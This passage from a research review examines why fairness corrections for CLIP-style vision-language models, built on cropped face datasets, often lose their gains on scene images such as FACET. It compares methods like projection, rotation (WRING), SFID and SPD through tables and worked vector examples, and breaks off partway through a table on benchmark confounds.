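For age, the gain had mostly disappeared on FairFace, before the test images changed from faces to scenes. Han and colleagues attribute the FACET result to small or obscured faces, but that can't explain the loss on FairFace, where the face fills the frame. The ViT-B/32 version kept much of its age gain on FairFace (a fall from 0.617 to 0.385), then lost nearly all of it on FACET.

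Balancing the results also has drawbacks. To return nearly as many women as men from FACET, a search has to pick women at about three times the rate of men. Han and colleagues give no figures on whether the FACET results still matched the query in other respects. For queries that name a gender, the share of the top ten results with the right gender fell slightly, from 69.2% to 67.2%. They also report that ImageNet accuracy rose from 68.3% to 70.4%, but balancing was off for almost all of those queries, and most of the rise came from using a larger CLIP model for the match scores. When they left balancing on for every query, in an experiment on age, ImageNet accuracy dropped to 54.0%. Searches for people might lose less accuracy than searches for objects, but the drop is large enough to justify measuring the effect on them. Balancing also takes about 0.47 seconds per query, roughly a hundred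 times as long as an ordinary search.

### Recognition and retrieval on everyday pictures

Lian and colleagues used the equal-opportunity gap, a measure that a surplus of men does not inflate. They tested CLIP with the ViT-L/14 encoder on two tasks. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the model classified people as blond or not blond, and the groups combined gender with age. On FACET, it classified people by occupation or pastime, and the groups were women and men.

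The table gives gaps in percentage points. The largest gap is for the worst hair colour or occupation, and the average gap covers all of FACET's occupations and pastimes. FairerCLIP trains an add-on that makes embeddings less dependent on a person's group. PRISM and RoboShot don't need pictures with group labels.

| Method | Uses labelled pictures | CelebA, largest gap | FACET, largest gap | FACET, average gap |
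|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | – | 45.0 | 49.8 | 8.9 |
| SFID | Yes | 41.6 | 49.8 | 9.3 |
| FairerCLIP | Yes | 41.4 | 50.1 | 9.2 |
| Biased Prompts | No | 42.1 | 50.2 | 9.0 |
| PRISM | No | 40.6 | 48.3 | 8.1 |
| RoboShot | No | 40.0 | 47.3 | 8.5 |
| Closed-form | No | 40.1 | 47.5 | 8.3 |

SFID, which overwrites the 50 dimensions most useful for predicting gender, lowered the largest gap on CelebA by 3.4 points. On FACET it left the largest gap at 49.8, which means that for one occupation or pastime CLIP still recognised one gender about 50 points more often than the other. The largest gap could miss improvements in other categories, but the average gap did not improve either. These results are better evidence of a lost gain than the MaxSkew scores on FACET, but they don't show that the kind of picture caused the loss, because the task and the groups changed too.

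Lian and colleagues conclude that methods built on labelled faces do poorly on pictures of whole people in varied scenes. Of the four methods that use no labelled pictures, three narrowed the gaps on FACET, though by less than on CelebA. One of those three is Lian and colleagues' own. The fourth method, Biased Prompts, did not narrow the gaps on FACET.

Their retrieval results contradict the conclusion more directly. They searched COCO and Flickr30K, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, and measured MaxSkew against each group's share of the collection. The groups were combinations of gender and skin tone on COCO, and women and men on Flickr30K. The scores here are multiplied by 100, and accuracy is the share of captions whose picture appeared in the top five results.

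| Method | COCO, MaxSkew | COCO, accuracy | Flickr30K, MaxSkew | Flickr30K, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 13.4 | 83.8% | 20.3 | 91.0% |
| SFID | 13.2 | 77.4% | 13.6 | 86.8% |
| Prompt Array | 12.8 | 77.2% | 12.9 | 87.2% |
| CLIP-clip | 9.9 | 76.1% | 11.7 | 87.7% |
| Closed-form | 10.1 | 81.1% | 11.8 | 90.4% |

On Flickr30K, SFID cut MaxSkew by a third. The favoured gender had appeared about 23% more often than its share of the collection, and with SFID it appeared about 15% more often. CLIP-clip, another method that relies on labelled faces, had the lowest MaxSkew on both collections, cutting it by 26% on COCO and 42% on Flickr30K.

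The same CLIP-clip method had a gain of only 4% on FACET in the comparison by Han and colleagues. The target share probably explains part of the difference. When the target is the collection's own gender make-up, a search that ignores gender scores close to 0, so a real gain can show up in the score. The queries, the photographs and the size of CLIP also differed. The target doesn't explain everything, because SFID hardly changed the score on COCO, where the target was also the collection's make-up.

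Some of the fall in MaxSkew may reflect less accurate search, because results in random order would also have little skew. SFID lowered accuracy by about 4 points on Flickr30K and 6 on COCO. But on Flickr30K the closed-form method reduced MaxSkew more than SFID did and lost less than one point of accuracy, so MaxSkew can fall there without making search much worse.

### When the training objective improves and fairness does not

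A gain can't carry over if it was never there. FairCLIP, which Yan Luo and co-workers proposed in 2024, fine-tunes CLIP on eye scans and summaries of the patients' clinical notes. Its training adds a penalty whenever one group's scans match their notes better or worse than those of patients in general:

loss = ordinary CLIP loss + λ × the sum over groups of distance(match scores of all patients, match scores of the group)

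The Sinkhorn distance is roughly the least effort needed to turn one set of scores into the other. Luo and co-workers reported that FairCLIP made the detection of glaucoma, an eye disease, fairer and more accurate.

Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, repeated the experiment with the official code and could not confirm this. As intended, the penalty reduced the average distance for Black patients, from about 12,200 after ordinary fine-tuning to 31 with FairCLIP. The table shows the gap between groups in glaucoma detection, on a measure that extends the equal-opportunity gap to false alarms. Each figure is the mean of three runs, followed by the standard deviation.

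| Trait | Ordinary fine-tuning | FairCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 12.1 ± 7.0 | 14.9 ± 3.3 |
| Gender | 6.2 ± 6.5 | 9.4 ± 1.8 |
| Ethnicity (Hispanic or not) | 16.1 ± 5.6 | 11.4 ± 7.7 |
| Preferred language | 17.4 ± 11.5 | 9.3 ± 9.2 |

With FairCLIP, the race and gender gaps grew and the ethnicity and language gaps shrank, but the runs varied so much that none of these changes is reliable. The ethnicity and language results also depend on very few patients, since about 96% of the patients were non-Hispanic and 97% preferred the same language. Accuracy fell for all four traits. The version of FairCLIP trained to equalise language groups had smaller race and gender gaps than the versions trained for race and gender.

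Bakker and colleagues also found that the official code departed from the published description and chose its final model on the test data, which can make results look better than they are. They wrote a version that followed the description, and it brought no consistent improvement either. They then trained and tested the method on FairFace for gender recognition. The gap between race groups fell from 14.1 to 13.1, a change again within the variation between runs.

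The penalty acts on how well a scan matches the patient's own notes, but the diagnosis depends on whether the scan is closer to "a photo of glaucoma" or "a photo of non-glaucoma". Two groups can therefore have identical match scores in training while the model diagnoses one of them less accurately.

### Which gains carried over

Gender corrections carried over best from one collection of cropped faces to another, at least in the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. Joint V-L's race correction carried over equally well in that setting. Some corrections developed on faces also reduced gender skew in searches of Flickr30K's everyday photographs. GAIC's error rate stayed lower when objects in COCO appeared with the other gender. RG-TTA balanced gender on FACET, but it did so by adjusting each search to the test collection.

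The gains of SFID and FairerCLIP on CelebA did not extend to recognising people's occupations on FACET. RG-TTA's gain on age did not carry over to FACET with either version of CLIP, and the Equalizer chose gender words better but produced more stereotyped captions. The same correction can therefore work on one dataset, trait or measure and do nothing, or harm, on another, and its score on the source dataset does not predict which. This makes the problem to explain narrower than a general collapse outside the source dataset.

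## The view that debiasing data covers too few kinds of image

The simplest explanation for these losses is that the debiasing methods were not trained on images like the ones they failed on. A method tuned on cropped faces learns what gender or race looks like in a cropped face, but almost nothing about the clothing, posture, tools and surroundings that can also differ between groups in a street scene. On this view, the solution is to include a wider range of images in the web data used for pretraining, the source dataset used for debiasing, and the tests.

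Several researchers have argued for parts of this view. Lian and colleagues blamed labelled faces for weak results in varied scenes. They avoided FairFace for their search tests because it has no captions, so a test on it can show whether the results are skewed but not whether the search found the right picture. In *VIGNETTE*, Raj, Wei and colleagues object that studies of bias often focus on portrait-style images.

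### Portraits and scenes as vectors

Suppose embeddings have only two axes, one for facial cues and one for clothing and surroundings. A developer averages the embeddings of men in portraits, does the same for women, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is (1, 0), since portraits show little besides the face. In whole scenes the difference is (1, 1), because clothing and surroundings vary with gender too. A projection built on portraits removes the first axis:

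portraits: (1, 0) → (0, 0)

scenes: (1, 1) → (0, 1)

The difference disappears in portraits. In scenes, its length falls from √2 (about 1.41) to 1, so 71% of it remains. A developer who tested only on portraits would think the problem was solved.

Mixing portraits and scenes reduces the difference left in scenes but brings some back in portraits. With equal numbers of each, the average difference is (1, 0.5). Removing that direction leaves 32% of the difference in scenes and 45% of the difference in portraits, where none had remained before. To remove the difference from both, the developer has to remove both axes, and the second may also hold useful information, such as whether someone is wearing a nurse's uniform.

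The example also suggests how RG-TTA could balance gender on FACET using averages from cropped faces. Estimating gender requires only one cue that carries over to the new images, whereas erasing it requires removing every cue.

### Faces against scenes in a direct test

The February 2026 study *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* directly compared face-only and full-scene data. Its method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts an embedding into a much longer list of numbers and then rebuilds the embedding from that list. For any one picture, nearly all the numbers are zero, so each number, or neuron, tends to correspond to something recognisable, such as an age group.

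The autoencoder was trained on pictures without group labels. The researchers then used labels to find neurons that were active for at least 90% of one group's pictures but under 90% of every other group's. They set the most active of these neurons to zero, rebuilt the embedding, and blended it with the original at a 60:40 ratio.

The researchers tried this on the chat model InternVL2-8B, asking questions about pictures of two people. The pictures don't contain the answers, so the correct reply is "cannot be determined". They trained the autoencoder on either FairFace's 86,744 faces or small synthetic sets they had adapted from the same benchmark as the questions. The sets for gender contained 206 scenes and 406 close-ups, and those for age contained 333 scenes and 511 close-ups.

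| Data for the autoencoder | Gender questions right, gender neurons off | Age questions right, age neurons off |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 83.8% | 43.1% |
| Synthetic scenes | 84.3% | 45.3% |
| Synthetic close-ups | 84.7% | 44.1% |
| FairFace | 86.7% | 47.5% |

Cropped faces gave the best results on a test that used scenes, contrary to what the view predicts. But the cropped-face set, FairFace, had about 420 times as many pictures as the scene set for gender, and they were real photographs. The two synthetic sets, one of close-ups and one of scenes, make a fairer comparison, and their results were mixed. Close-ups led by 0.4 points on gender, about 12 of 3,094 questions, while scenes led by 1.2 points on age. When a language model graded the answers instead of a fixed rule, the close-ups' lead on gender grew to 1.4 points. Results from a few hundred synthetic scenes can't show how well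 a large collection of real ones would work.

In the same study, switching off the gender neurons in CLIP's image encoder lowered gender MaxSkew on FairFace from roughly 0.2 to 0.139, but switching off random neurons lowered it to 0.141. Almost all of the gender gain therefore came from passing the embedding through a network that had learned only from faces. For age and race, switching off the chosen neurons worked better than switching off random ones. The method's gain also carried over to two other collections, Pairs and PATA, the second of which shows people in 24 kinds of scene. Average MaxSkew fell from 0.182 to 0.121, although it rose slightly for PATA's queries about activities.

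### Differences inside one label

A dataset's labels can also be too coarse. FairFace puts all Indian faces in one group. Search results split equally among the seven race groups would score a perfect 0 on race MaxSkew, even if every Indian face came from the same state.

Mohsin, Khan and colleagues (2026) collected 7,200 faces for *IndicFairFace*, with 100 women and 100 men from each of India's 28 states and 8 union territories. They set aside half for testing and searched that half with phrases such as "Indian person". In three families of CLIP-style models, 220 to 250 of the top 500 results came from five places: Rajasthan, Uttar Pradesh, Tamil Nadu, Puducherry and Gujarat. An even spread would have given those five about 69. Faces from Nagaland, Mizoram and Sikkim, among others, appeared one to three times in some models' results and not at all in others.

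To correct this, the researchers trained a classifier to predict which state each face came from using its embedding, removed the directions the classifier relied on, and repeated the process. The number of faces from Rajasthan in the top 500 fell from 40–50 to 25–35, while the numbers from Nagaland and Mizoram rose to 10–15 each. Accuracy on unrelated tasks hardly changed.

These were still cropped faces from the same dataset, so we can't draw conclusions about scenes from the result. The states had equal numbers of images but not necessarily equal variety, because Mohsin and colleagues added flipped, rotated or recoloured copies where a state had too few faces. In a mock recruitment test, one CLIP model matched 22% of faces from Arunachal Pradesh with "Indian candidate" rather than "foreign candidate" before debiasing, and 100% afterwards. But all the faces in that test were Indian, so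 a model that labelled everyone in the world Indian would also have scored 100%. One step of the method even moves embeddings back towards phrases such as "Indian person". The study is therefore stronger evidence that a broad label hides bias than that finer labels remove it.

### What the model learned before debiasing

The pictures that a CLIP-style model first trains on clearly affect its bias. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* examined 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor", and calculated how often women appeared in the pictures whose captions used each word. It compared this with how much closer CLIP placed the word to pictures of women than to pictures of men. A linear fit explained 71% of the variation between words when the test pictures came from LAION itself, 64% when they came from PHASE and 57% when they were faces from another collection. The results for race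 were inconclusive because too few of the pictures captioned with these words showed non-white people. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, by Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, also found that training data predicts bias, across 131 CLIP models and 26 datasets.

Training data also affects how well debiasing works. *Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) compares OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, an open counterpart trained on 400 million or 2 billion image-text pairs from LAION. It measures the relative gap between how often each model matches women's and men's faces with a crime-related phrase, so rates of 12% and 8% give a gap of 0.5. The paper calls this "Max Skew", but unlike the MaxSkew used elsewhere, it has no logarithm. SANER, one of the three debiasing methods tested, needs no group labels. It trains a small layer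 on the text encoder so that a neutral phrase is equally far from its female and male versions.

| Model | Training pairs | Original gap | Biased Prompts | Prompt Array | SANER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 400 million, OpenAI | 1.19 | 0.11 | – | – |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 400 million, OpenAI | 0.23 | 1.09 | – | – |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-B/32 | 400 million, LAION | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
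| OpenCLIP, ViT-L/14 | 400 million, LAION | 2.18 | 0.12 | 2.23 | 2.84 |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-B/32 | 2 billion, LAION | 1.07 | 0.59 | 1.12 | 1.89 |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-L/14 | 2 billion, LAION | 2.65 | 0.79 | 1.96 | 1.92 |

In the larger models trained on 400 million pairs, Biased Prompts nearly closed the gender gap on FairFace when the pairs came from LAION, but made it almost five times as large when they came from OpenAI. Biased Prompts widened the racial gap in all four OpenCLIP models, while SANER narrowed it in all four.

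This fits the claim that data matters, but not the narrower claim about cropped faces, because Biased Prompts uses no pictures. The size of the encoder mattered about as much as the data. On OpenAI's data, the same method removed most of the gap in the smaller model but created one in the larger model. More data of the same kind did not help either, since the original gaps on FairFace were wider with 2 billion LAION pairs than with 400 million. Al Sahili and colleagues recommend rebalancing the training data by group, but they did not test this.

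### Curated data is not balanced data

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 CLIP-style models from 24 training datasets. They scored each model by its accuracy on the group it handled worst, known as worst-group accuracy. One task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, with groups defined by gender and hair colour. The other, UrbanCars, was to tell city cars from country cars after the benchmark's makers had pasted them onto misleading backgrounds, next to objects such as a traffic light or a cow. Sarridis and colleagues report that curated data improved worst-group accuracy by up to 25 percentage points. "Curated" here mostly means that the developers had selected better image-text pairs, not that they had balanced women and men.

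The table shows three pairs of datasets of similar size. The figures are averages over the models that learned from each one.

| Training data | Selection | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFNDR-2B | Curated | 78.4% | 78.0% | 78.7% |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | Unfiltered | 75.0% | 77.7% | 54.1% |
| DataComp-1B | Curated | 77.3% | 81.1% | 62.0% |
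| CommonPool-1B | Unfiltered | 54.0% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| MetaCLIP-400M | Curated | 69.1% | 74.7% | 47.5% |
| LAION-400M | Loosely filtered | 67.4% | 79.0% | 60.3% |

The 25-point gain is the difference on cars between the datasets in the first two rows. Those datasets tied on CelebA, the only bias test of the two that shows people. DataComp-1B beat CommonPool-1B by 28 points on CelebA, but the CommonPool models were also 23 points worse at recognising objects, so curation may just have produced better models overall. In the last pair, the curated dataset did worse on both bias tests.

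The amount of training data correlated with worst-group accuracy more consistently than model size did. The rank correlation for data was 0.57 on CelebA and 0.41 on UrbanCars, compared with 0.48 and 0.05 for model size. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the wider gaps that Al Sahili and colleagues found with more LAION data, because the worst group's accuracy can rise without narrowing the gap if the other groups' accuracy rises at least as much.

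### The limits of balancing

Data balancing means adding, dropping or reweighting pictures until the groups appear equally often. If a dataset has 100 women, 80 of them in kitchens, and 100 men, 20 of them in kitchens, gender is balanced, but 80% of the people in kitchens are women. This may be why training Tang and colleagues' captioner on equal numbers of women and men barely reduced its errors on women.

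FairFace has a similar flaw. Half the people in the autoencoder study's test set were women, but the proportion varied between age groups, and 10 of the 25 age neurons responded more to one gender. With the rebuilt embedding at full strength, switching off the age neurons lowered gender MaxSkew to 0.092, while switching off the gender neurons lowered it only to 0.105.

A developer could balance every combination instead, but the number of combinations grows quickly. FairFace's two genders, seven race groups and nine age groups make 126 combinations. Multiplying these by FACET's 52 occupations and pastimes gives 6,552, and 100 people for each would require about 13 times as many people as FACET contains. Even this would leave out backgrounds and objects, which *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) reports can change a measured bias.

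Labels for all these people are becoming easier to produce but not much more certain. The LAION researchers labelled nearly 200 million people automatically. On a sample of 648 pictures, their classifier agreed with human annotators on race about as well as two annotators agreed with each other, with scores of 0.638 and 0.654 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Because the labels are sensitive, the researchers release them only on request, for studies of bias and not for uses such as surveillance or profiling.

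Some methods avoid the problem by using no labelled pictures. Three of them narrowed the recognition gaps on FACET, while methods built on labelled faces did not. In the autoencoder study, a version that learned from captions cut gender MaxSkew on FairFace from 0.219 to 0.071 for queries with adjectives, while the version that learned from faces cut it only to 0.142. With a larger CLIP model, the version that learned from faces did better. These results weaken the claim that labelled pictures of every setting are necessary. A defender of broader data could reply that a short list of phrases is also a narrow dataset, and Biased Prompts' uneven record supports that.

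### A prediction specific to this view

If the view is right, changing only the kind of picture in the source dataset should change how much of the gain carries over to new data. A developer could build one correction from the cropped faces of the labelled people in PHASE and another from the whole pictures, then test both on FACET. The people, labels and number of examples would be the same, but the correction built from whole pictures should keep more of its gain. There would be no reason to expect that difference if the loss came from the test pictures or a model's later training.

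If this view is right, adding more faces should also do little to reduce bias on scenes. The figures from Han and colleagues are consistent with this, as far as MaxSkew on FACET can measure it. Moving from UTKFace to the much larger FairFace lowered Joint V-L's gender score on FACET only from 0.456 to 0.446, and raised CLIP-clip's from 0.459 to 0.478.

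## The view that removing one trait leaves other cues in place

Even a correction built from every kind of picture could fail, because an embedding encodes gender through many cues. Hair, clothing, posture and setting all correlate with gender in web pictures, and some also correlate with occupation, age or race. Deleting one gender direction removes only the information along that direction. The remaining cues can still separate women from men, and they now influence the result more. On this view, a method scores well on its source dataset because the tester measures only the deleted trait there. It does worse on new images if the remaining cues differ more between groups in those images.

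According to MIT News in *Solving the “Whac-a-mole dilemma”* (2026), researchers have used the term “Whac-A-Mole dilemma” since 2023 for the tendency of one bias to grow when another shrinks.

### What deletion does to the other cues

Suppose the embedding of a search query has three parts: 0.80 for gender (a lean towards "man"), 0.36 for background and 0.48 for occupation. Its length is 1. Deleting gender shortens it to 0.60, and dividing by 0.60 restores the length:

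(0.80, 0.36, 0.48) → (0, 0.36, 0.48) → (0, 0.60, 0.80)

Background and occupation now count for two-thirds more than before, although nobody meant to change them.

The rescaling multiplies every image's score by the same number, so it can't reorder the search results by itself. The order changes because the gender term is gone and the remaining cues decide the ranking. For example, the original query gives 0.86 to a picture of a man doing the right job in a plain setting, (0.60, 0, 0.80), and 0.58 to a picture of someone of unclear gender in a setting typical of the job, (0, 0.80, 0.60). After the deletion, the scores are 0.64 and 0.96. The second picture now ranks higher because of its background, although the first matches the occupation better. If one racial group appears in that setting more often, the search now favours that group.

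When a developer corrects the image embeddings too, the rescaling does affect the order, because each image has its own factor. Other cues grow most in the images where gender was most visible. The man's picture has a length of 0.80 left, so rescaling it to full length increases its other cues by a quarter. The second picture had no gender part, so it stays the same.

### Rotation instead of projection

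Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *Wring Out the Bias*, derived a formula for this side effect. They define a query's bias as its cosine with one group minus its cosine with another. If p is the part of the query v that projection removes, the bias on any other trait becomes:

bias after = (length of v ÷ length of (v − p)) × bias before + shift

The factor in brackets is above 1 whenever projection removes anything. In the example it is 1 ÷ 0.60, or 1.67. The shift can be positive or negative, depending on how the deleted part related to the other trait. When the two traits lie at right angles in the embedding, the shift is zero and projection always strengthens any bias on the other trait. Race and gender are nearly at right angles in practice, with an average cosine of at most about 0.03 between their directions.

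Walter Gerych told MIT News, "You inadvertently squish everything around." As an example, co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi said that removing racial bias from a search for pictures of clinical staff could amplify gender bias.

Their alternative, WRING (Weighted Rotational Debiasing), replaces the gender part with another of the same length that matches every group equally:

rotated v = v − p + (length of p) × w

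The vector w has length 1, lies in the span of the group directions and has the same cosine with each of them. In the example, the query has 0.80 for "man" and 0 for "woman". Rotation changes both to 0.57 and leaves background at 0.36 and occupation at 0.48. The query still has length 1, so it doesn't need rescaling.

The table adds a third picture, of a woman doing the same job in the same plain setting as the man.

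| Query | Man, plain setting | Woman, plain setting | Gender unclear, typical setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| After projection | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| After rotation | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.58 |

Both methods treat the man and the woman alike. Rotation also leaves the third score unchanged, though it still favours pictures in which a person's gender is visible.

### Side effects in real searches

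Gerych and colleagues tested three versions of CLIP on four image collections: FairFace and CelebA for race and gender, Spawrious for dog breeds and backgrounds, and a set of fashion photographs for season, colour and gender. In each test, they corrected for bias on one trait, left another uncorrected, and measured how far each group's share of the top results differed from its share of the collection. Queries about people used words such as "attractive", "ambitious" and "exotic".

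The table gives averages for corrections that took their group directions from images. Bias on the corrected trait is in percentage points.

| CLIP version | Corrected trait, original | Corrected trait, projection | Corrected trait, rotation | Other trait, projection | Other trait, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 16.7 | 4.8 | 4.8 | +26.7% | +0.4% |
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 13.5 | 4.7 | 4.5 | +20.8% | −1.5% |
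| ViT-L/14, LAION | 14.5 | 4.0 | 4.4 | +5.3% | +1.6% |

Rotation reduced the targeted bias about as much as projection did and hardly changed the other bias. The side effects of projection varied widely, by 16 to 21 percentage points around each average, so the 5.3% rise in the last row could be due to chance. Taking the directions from phrases, as *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* does, had almost no side effects but also little benefit. Projection then lowered the targeted bias only from 16.7 to 15.0 in the first model and raised it in the other two.

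The worst side effects occurred on CelebA. When the researchers used projection to remove race from OpenAI's ViT-L/14 model and searched for words about behaviour, racial bias fell from 6.2 to 4.3 points, but gender bias changed by 20.5 points. They report only the size of that change, but gender bias started at 17.7 and can't fall below 0, so it must have risen to about 38. With rotation, gender bias changed by 0.5 points. The racial figures are less certain because the labels for who in CelebA was Black or white were CLIP's own predictions. On FairFace, projection changed the untargeted bias by 0.6 to 3.6 points.

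A second experiment corrected for gender and then tested how accurately the model recognised hair colour in CelebA. The table shows the accuracy gap between groups, in percentage points.

| Trait | Original | Projection | Rotation | FairerCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (corrected) | 17.0 | 11.9 | 9.2 | 11.7 |
| Age | 1.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 13.5 |
| Skin tone | 5.3 | 6.4 | 8.9 | 12.8 |
| Nose shape | 5.0 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 13.5 |

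All three methods narrowed the gender gap and widened every other gap. Rotation widened the skin-tone gap more than projection did. In the formula, right angles protect other traits, but those angles are only approximate in a real model. Equal cosines also don't guarantee equal accuracy.

### Why deleting dimensions leaves gender behind

SFID, which overwrites the dimensions most useful for predicting gender, works only if a trait occupies a few dimensions of its own. In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on CLIP ViT-B/32, whose embeddings have 512 dimensions. They identified the 100 dimensions that best predicted each trait in FairFace. Gender shared 37 of its 100 with race and 31 with age, more than the roughly 20 that two random sets of 100 would share. Age and race shared 20, which is no more than expected by chance.

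The race and gender directions can be nearly at right angles and still use the same dimensions. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but both use the same two dimensions. A method that deletes whole dimensions therefore damages both traits, while one that deletes only one trait's direction can leave the other trait intact.

The dimensions most important for gender also differ between datasets. Only 40 of the top 100 in FairFace were also in the top 100 in FACET. A correction that overwrites FairFace's top 100 therefore misses 60 of FACET's, which could help explain why SFID did not reduce recognition gaps on FACET.

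Even on FairFace, overwriting 100 dimensions removed very little information about gender or race. Zhao and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on the edited embeddings, and it identified gender with 94.0% accuracy, down from 94.7% before the edit. For race, accuracy fell from 71.4% to 70.9%.

One alternative, SPD (Subspace Projection Debiasing), trains a linear classifier to predict the trait, deletes the directions the classifier used, and repeats the process on what is left. It then fills the deleted directions with average values, as SFID does. Deleting one direction left gender 92.9% predictable. Deleting five reduced this to 67.7%, while race and age remained as predictable as before.

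The next table shows test results for other kinds of pictures. The FACET score is the average difference, in percentage points, between how often the model assigns each occupation to women and to men. The Flickr30K score is a variant of MaxSkew for the top 100 results.

| Model | FACET, original | FACET, SFID | FACET, SPD | Flickr30K, original | Flickr30K, SFID | Flickr30K, SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
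| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 11.08 | 9.63 | 9.55 | 0.188 | 0.141 | 0.118 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 11.60 | 10.15 | 9.94 | 0.172 | 0.074 | 0.070 |
| XVLM | 11.72 | 9.91 | 9.85 | 0.236 | 0.203 | 0.186 |

SPD had the best score every time, but on FACET it beat SFID by at most 0.21 points, with standard deviations of about 0.8. This is a problem for the argument, because SPD removed far more gender information from FairFace embeddings than SFID did, yet the two performed almost equally on street scenes. Either SPD's directions also fit FACET poorly, or the information that a new classifier can recover has little to do with how CLIP assigns occupations. We can't determine which from the FACET score. The score is also calculated without the true answers, so even a perfect model would score above 0 if women and men in the collection had different jobs.

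### How much to delete

Gains from some removal methods do carry over to new data, which a strong version of this view would rule out. Joint V-L's gender gain carried over from UTKFace to FairFace, and the closed-form method narrowed the recognition gaps on FACET. Cropped faces may offer few substitutes for the deleted cues, which could reconcile the FairFace result with this view, but not the FACET result.

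The closed-form result suggests that projection causes trouble partly because it usually deletes any meaning that the group phrases share, such as "doctor". Gerych and colleagues used the average embeddings of men's and women's pictures, which also have much in common. If the developer deletes only the difference between "man" and "woman" in the worked example, the other cues grow by 21% instead of 67%. The man and the woman then both score 0.76 and the third picture scores 0.70, which is the same ranking as after rotation. With two groups, the two methods differ only in how much weight they give to what the groups share. Some of the harm that Gerych and colleagues attribute to projection may therefore come from deleting too much, but they did not test the narrower version on image directions.

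Deleting more directions to catch every substitute has the same drawback. When Zhao and colleagues removed ten directions for age instead of five, accuracy at predicting gender fell from 94.0% to 55.5%, close to chance. On Flickr30K, removing ten gender directions instead of five left the skew almost unchanged at 0.117, but the share of captions for which the matching picture ranked first fell from 57.0% to 55.3%.

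The loss of meaning is easier to see in image generators that use CLIP's text encoder. Lian and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for people of a stated gender in various jobs, and annotators checked the pictures for the prompts with the poorest matches. The original model showed the correct gender in 75.4% of these pictures, compared with 53.4% with full projection and 74.6% with the closed-form method. Both methods balanced the results of neutral prompts about equally well.

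No developer can list every trait that needs protection, and correcting each listed trait separately isn't enough. If half the results show lighter-skinned women and the other half darker-skinned men, the results are balanced by gender and by skin tone but include no darker-skinned women. Lian and colleagues' method can correct such combinations together, but only for groups that someone has named. Rotation also needs a named trait, but it should disturb the unnamed ones less.

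### Does another bias rise?

If this view is right, reducing one bias should increase others even on the source dataset. A lack of variety in the training pictures gives no reason to expect this. The hair-colour experiment fits the prediction, since all nine untargeted gaps grew. The sparse-autoencoder study is evidence against it, because switching off age neurons also reduced gender skew.

Tests on language models, which involve no images, also give mixed results. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four debiasing methods, two of them forms of projection, to ten models. Correcting one kind of stereotype often strengthened others or made the models less coherent. But their benchmark has only 78 examples about religion, so a few changed answers can move the religion score by several points.

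In *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that debiasing for only gender and race also reduced stereotyping by religion, nationality and social class. They fine-tuned models to make the same predictions when only the demographic word in a sentence changed. Fine-tuning can teach a model to ignore demographic words in general, whereas projection removes one part of the model's representation and leaves the rest unchanged. The prediction that other cues will remain is therefore safer for methods that delete a trait, such as projection, than for debiasing as a whole.

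Side effects are also easy to miss. For instance, Han and colleagues corrected one trait at a time, and they warn that the goals for several traits may conflict.

This evidence does not yet show that substitute cues cause the losses on new data. Gerych and colleagues took their group directions from a fifth of the dataset they tested on, so the kind of image never changed. A direct test would build both a projection and a rotation for gender on FairFace, then measure gender and skin-tone gaps on FACET. If substitute cues cause the losses, rotation should keep more of its reduction in the gender gap and widen the skin-tone gap less. If both methods lose their gains equally, the more likely cause is that the directions don't fit the new images.

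## The view that benchmarks measure backgrounds as well as bias

The two explanations above depend on benchmark scores being accurate measures of bias. But in most photo collections, women and men appear in different places and with different objects, and a model responds to these surroundings as well as to the person. A bias score can therefore combine both responses, so a gain on one benchmark may not have made the model fairer.

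Suppose a model answers the question "Is this person athletic?". It says "yes" 5 percentage points more often if the person is a man and 20 points more often if there is a ball in the picture. In one collection, balls appear in 60% of the pictures of men and 40% of the pictures of women:

measured gap = 5 + 20 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 9 points

A debiasing method that makes the model ignore balls lowers the gap from 9 points to 5. In a second collection, where balls are equally common with both genders, the gap is 5 points before and after debiasing, so the gain seems to have vanished. The method never changed the model's response to men and women. In a third collection, where balls appear with 30% of men and 55% of women, the original model would have a gap of 0 and appear unbiased.

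### How much the surroundings reveal

*Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022) reduced each picture to its average red, green and blue values. A classifier could still tell pictures of women from pictures of men slightly better than chance (50%), scoring 58.0% on COCO and 59.1% on OpenImages. The paper concludes that attempts to remove every such cue may be futile.

*Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* extended this test to four benchmarks: COCO, FACET, PHASE and MIAP, a labelled subset of OpenImages. The researchers excluded pictures with multiple people, balanced the genders, and trained classifiers on one kind of information at a time. For colour, they shrank the picture to 8 × 8 pixels, and for lighting, they kept only averaged values from an 8 × 8 grid. For objects, they used a list from an object detector, and for background, they blacked out the person. The table shows how often the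 classifiers guessed the person's gender correctly.

| Benchmark | Colour | Lighting | Objects | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
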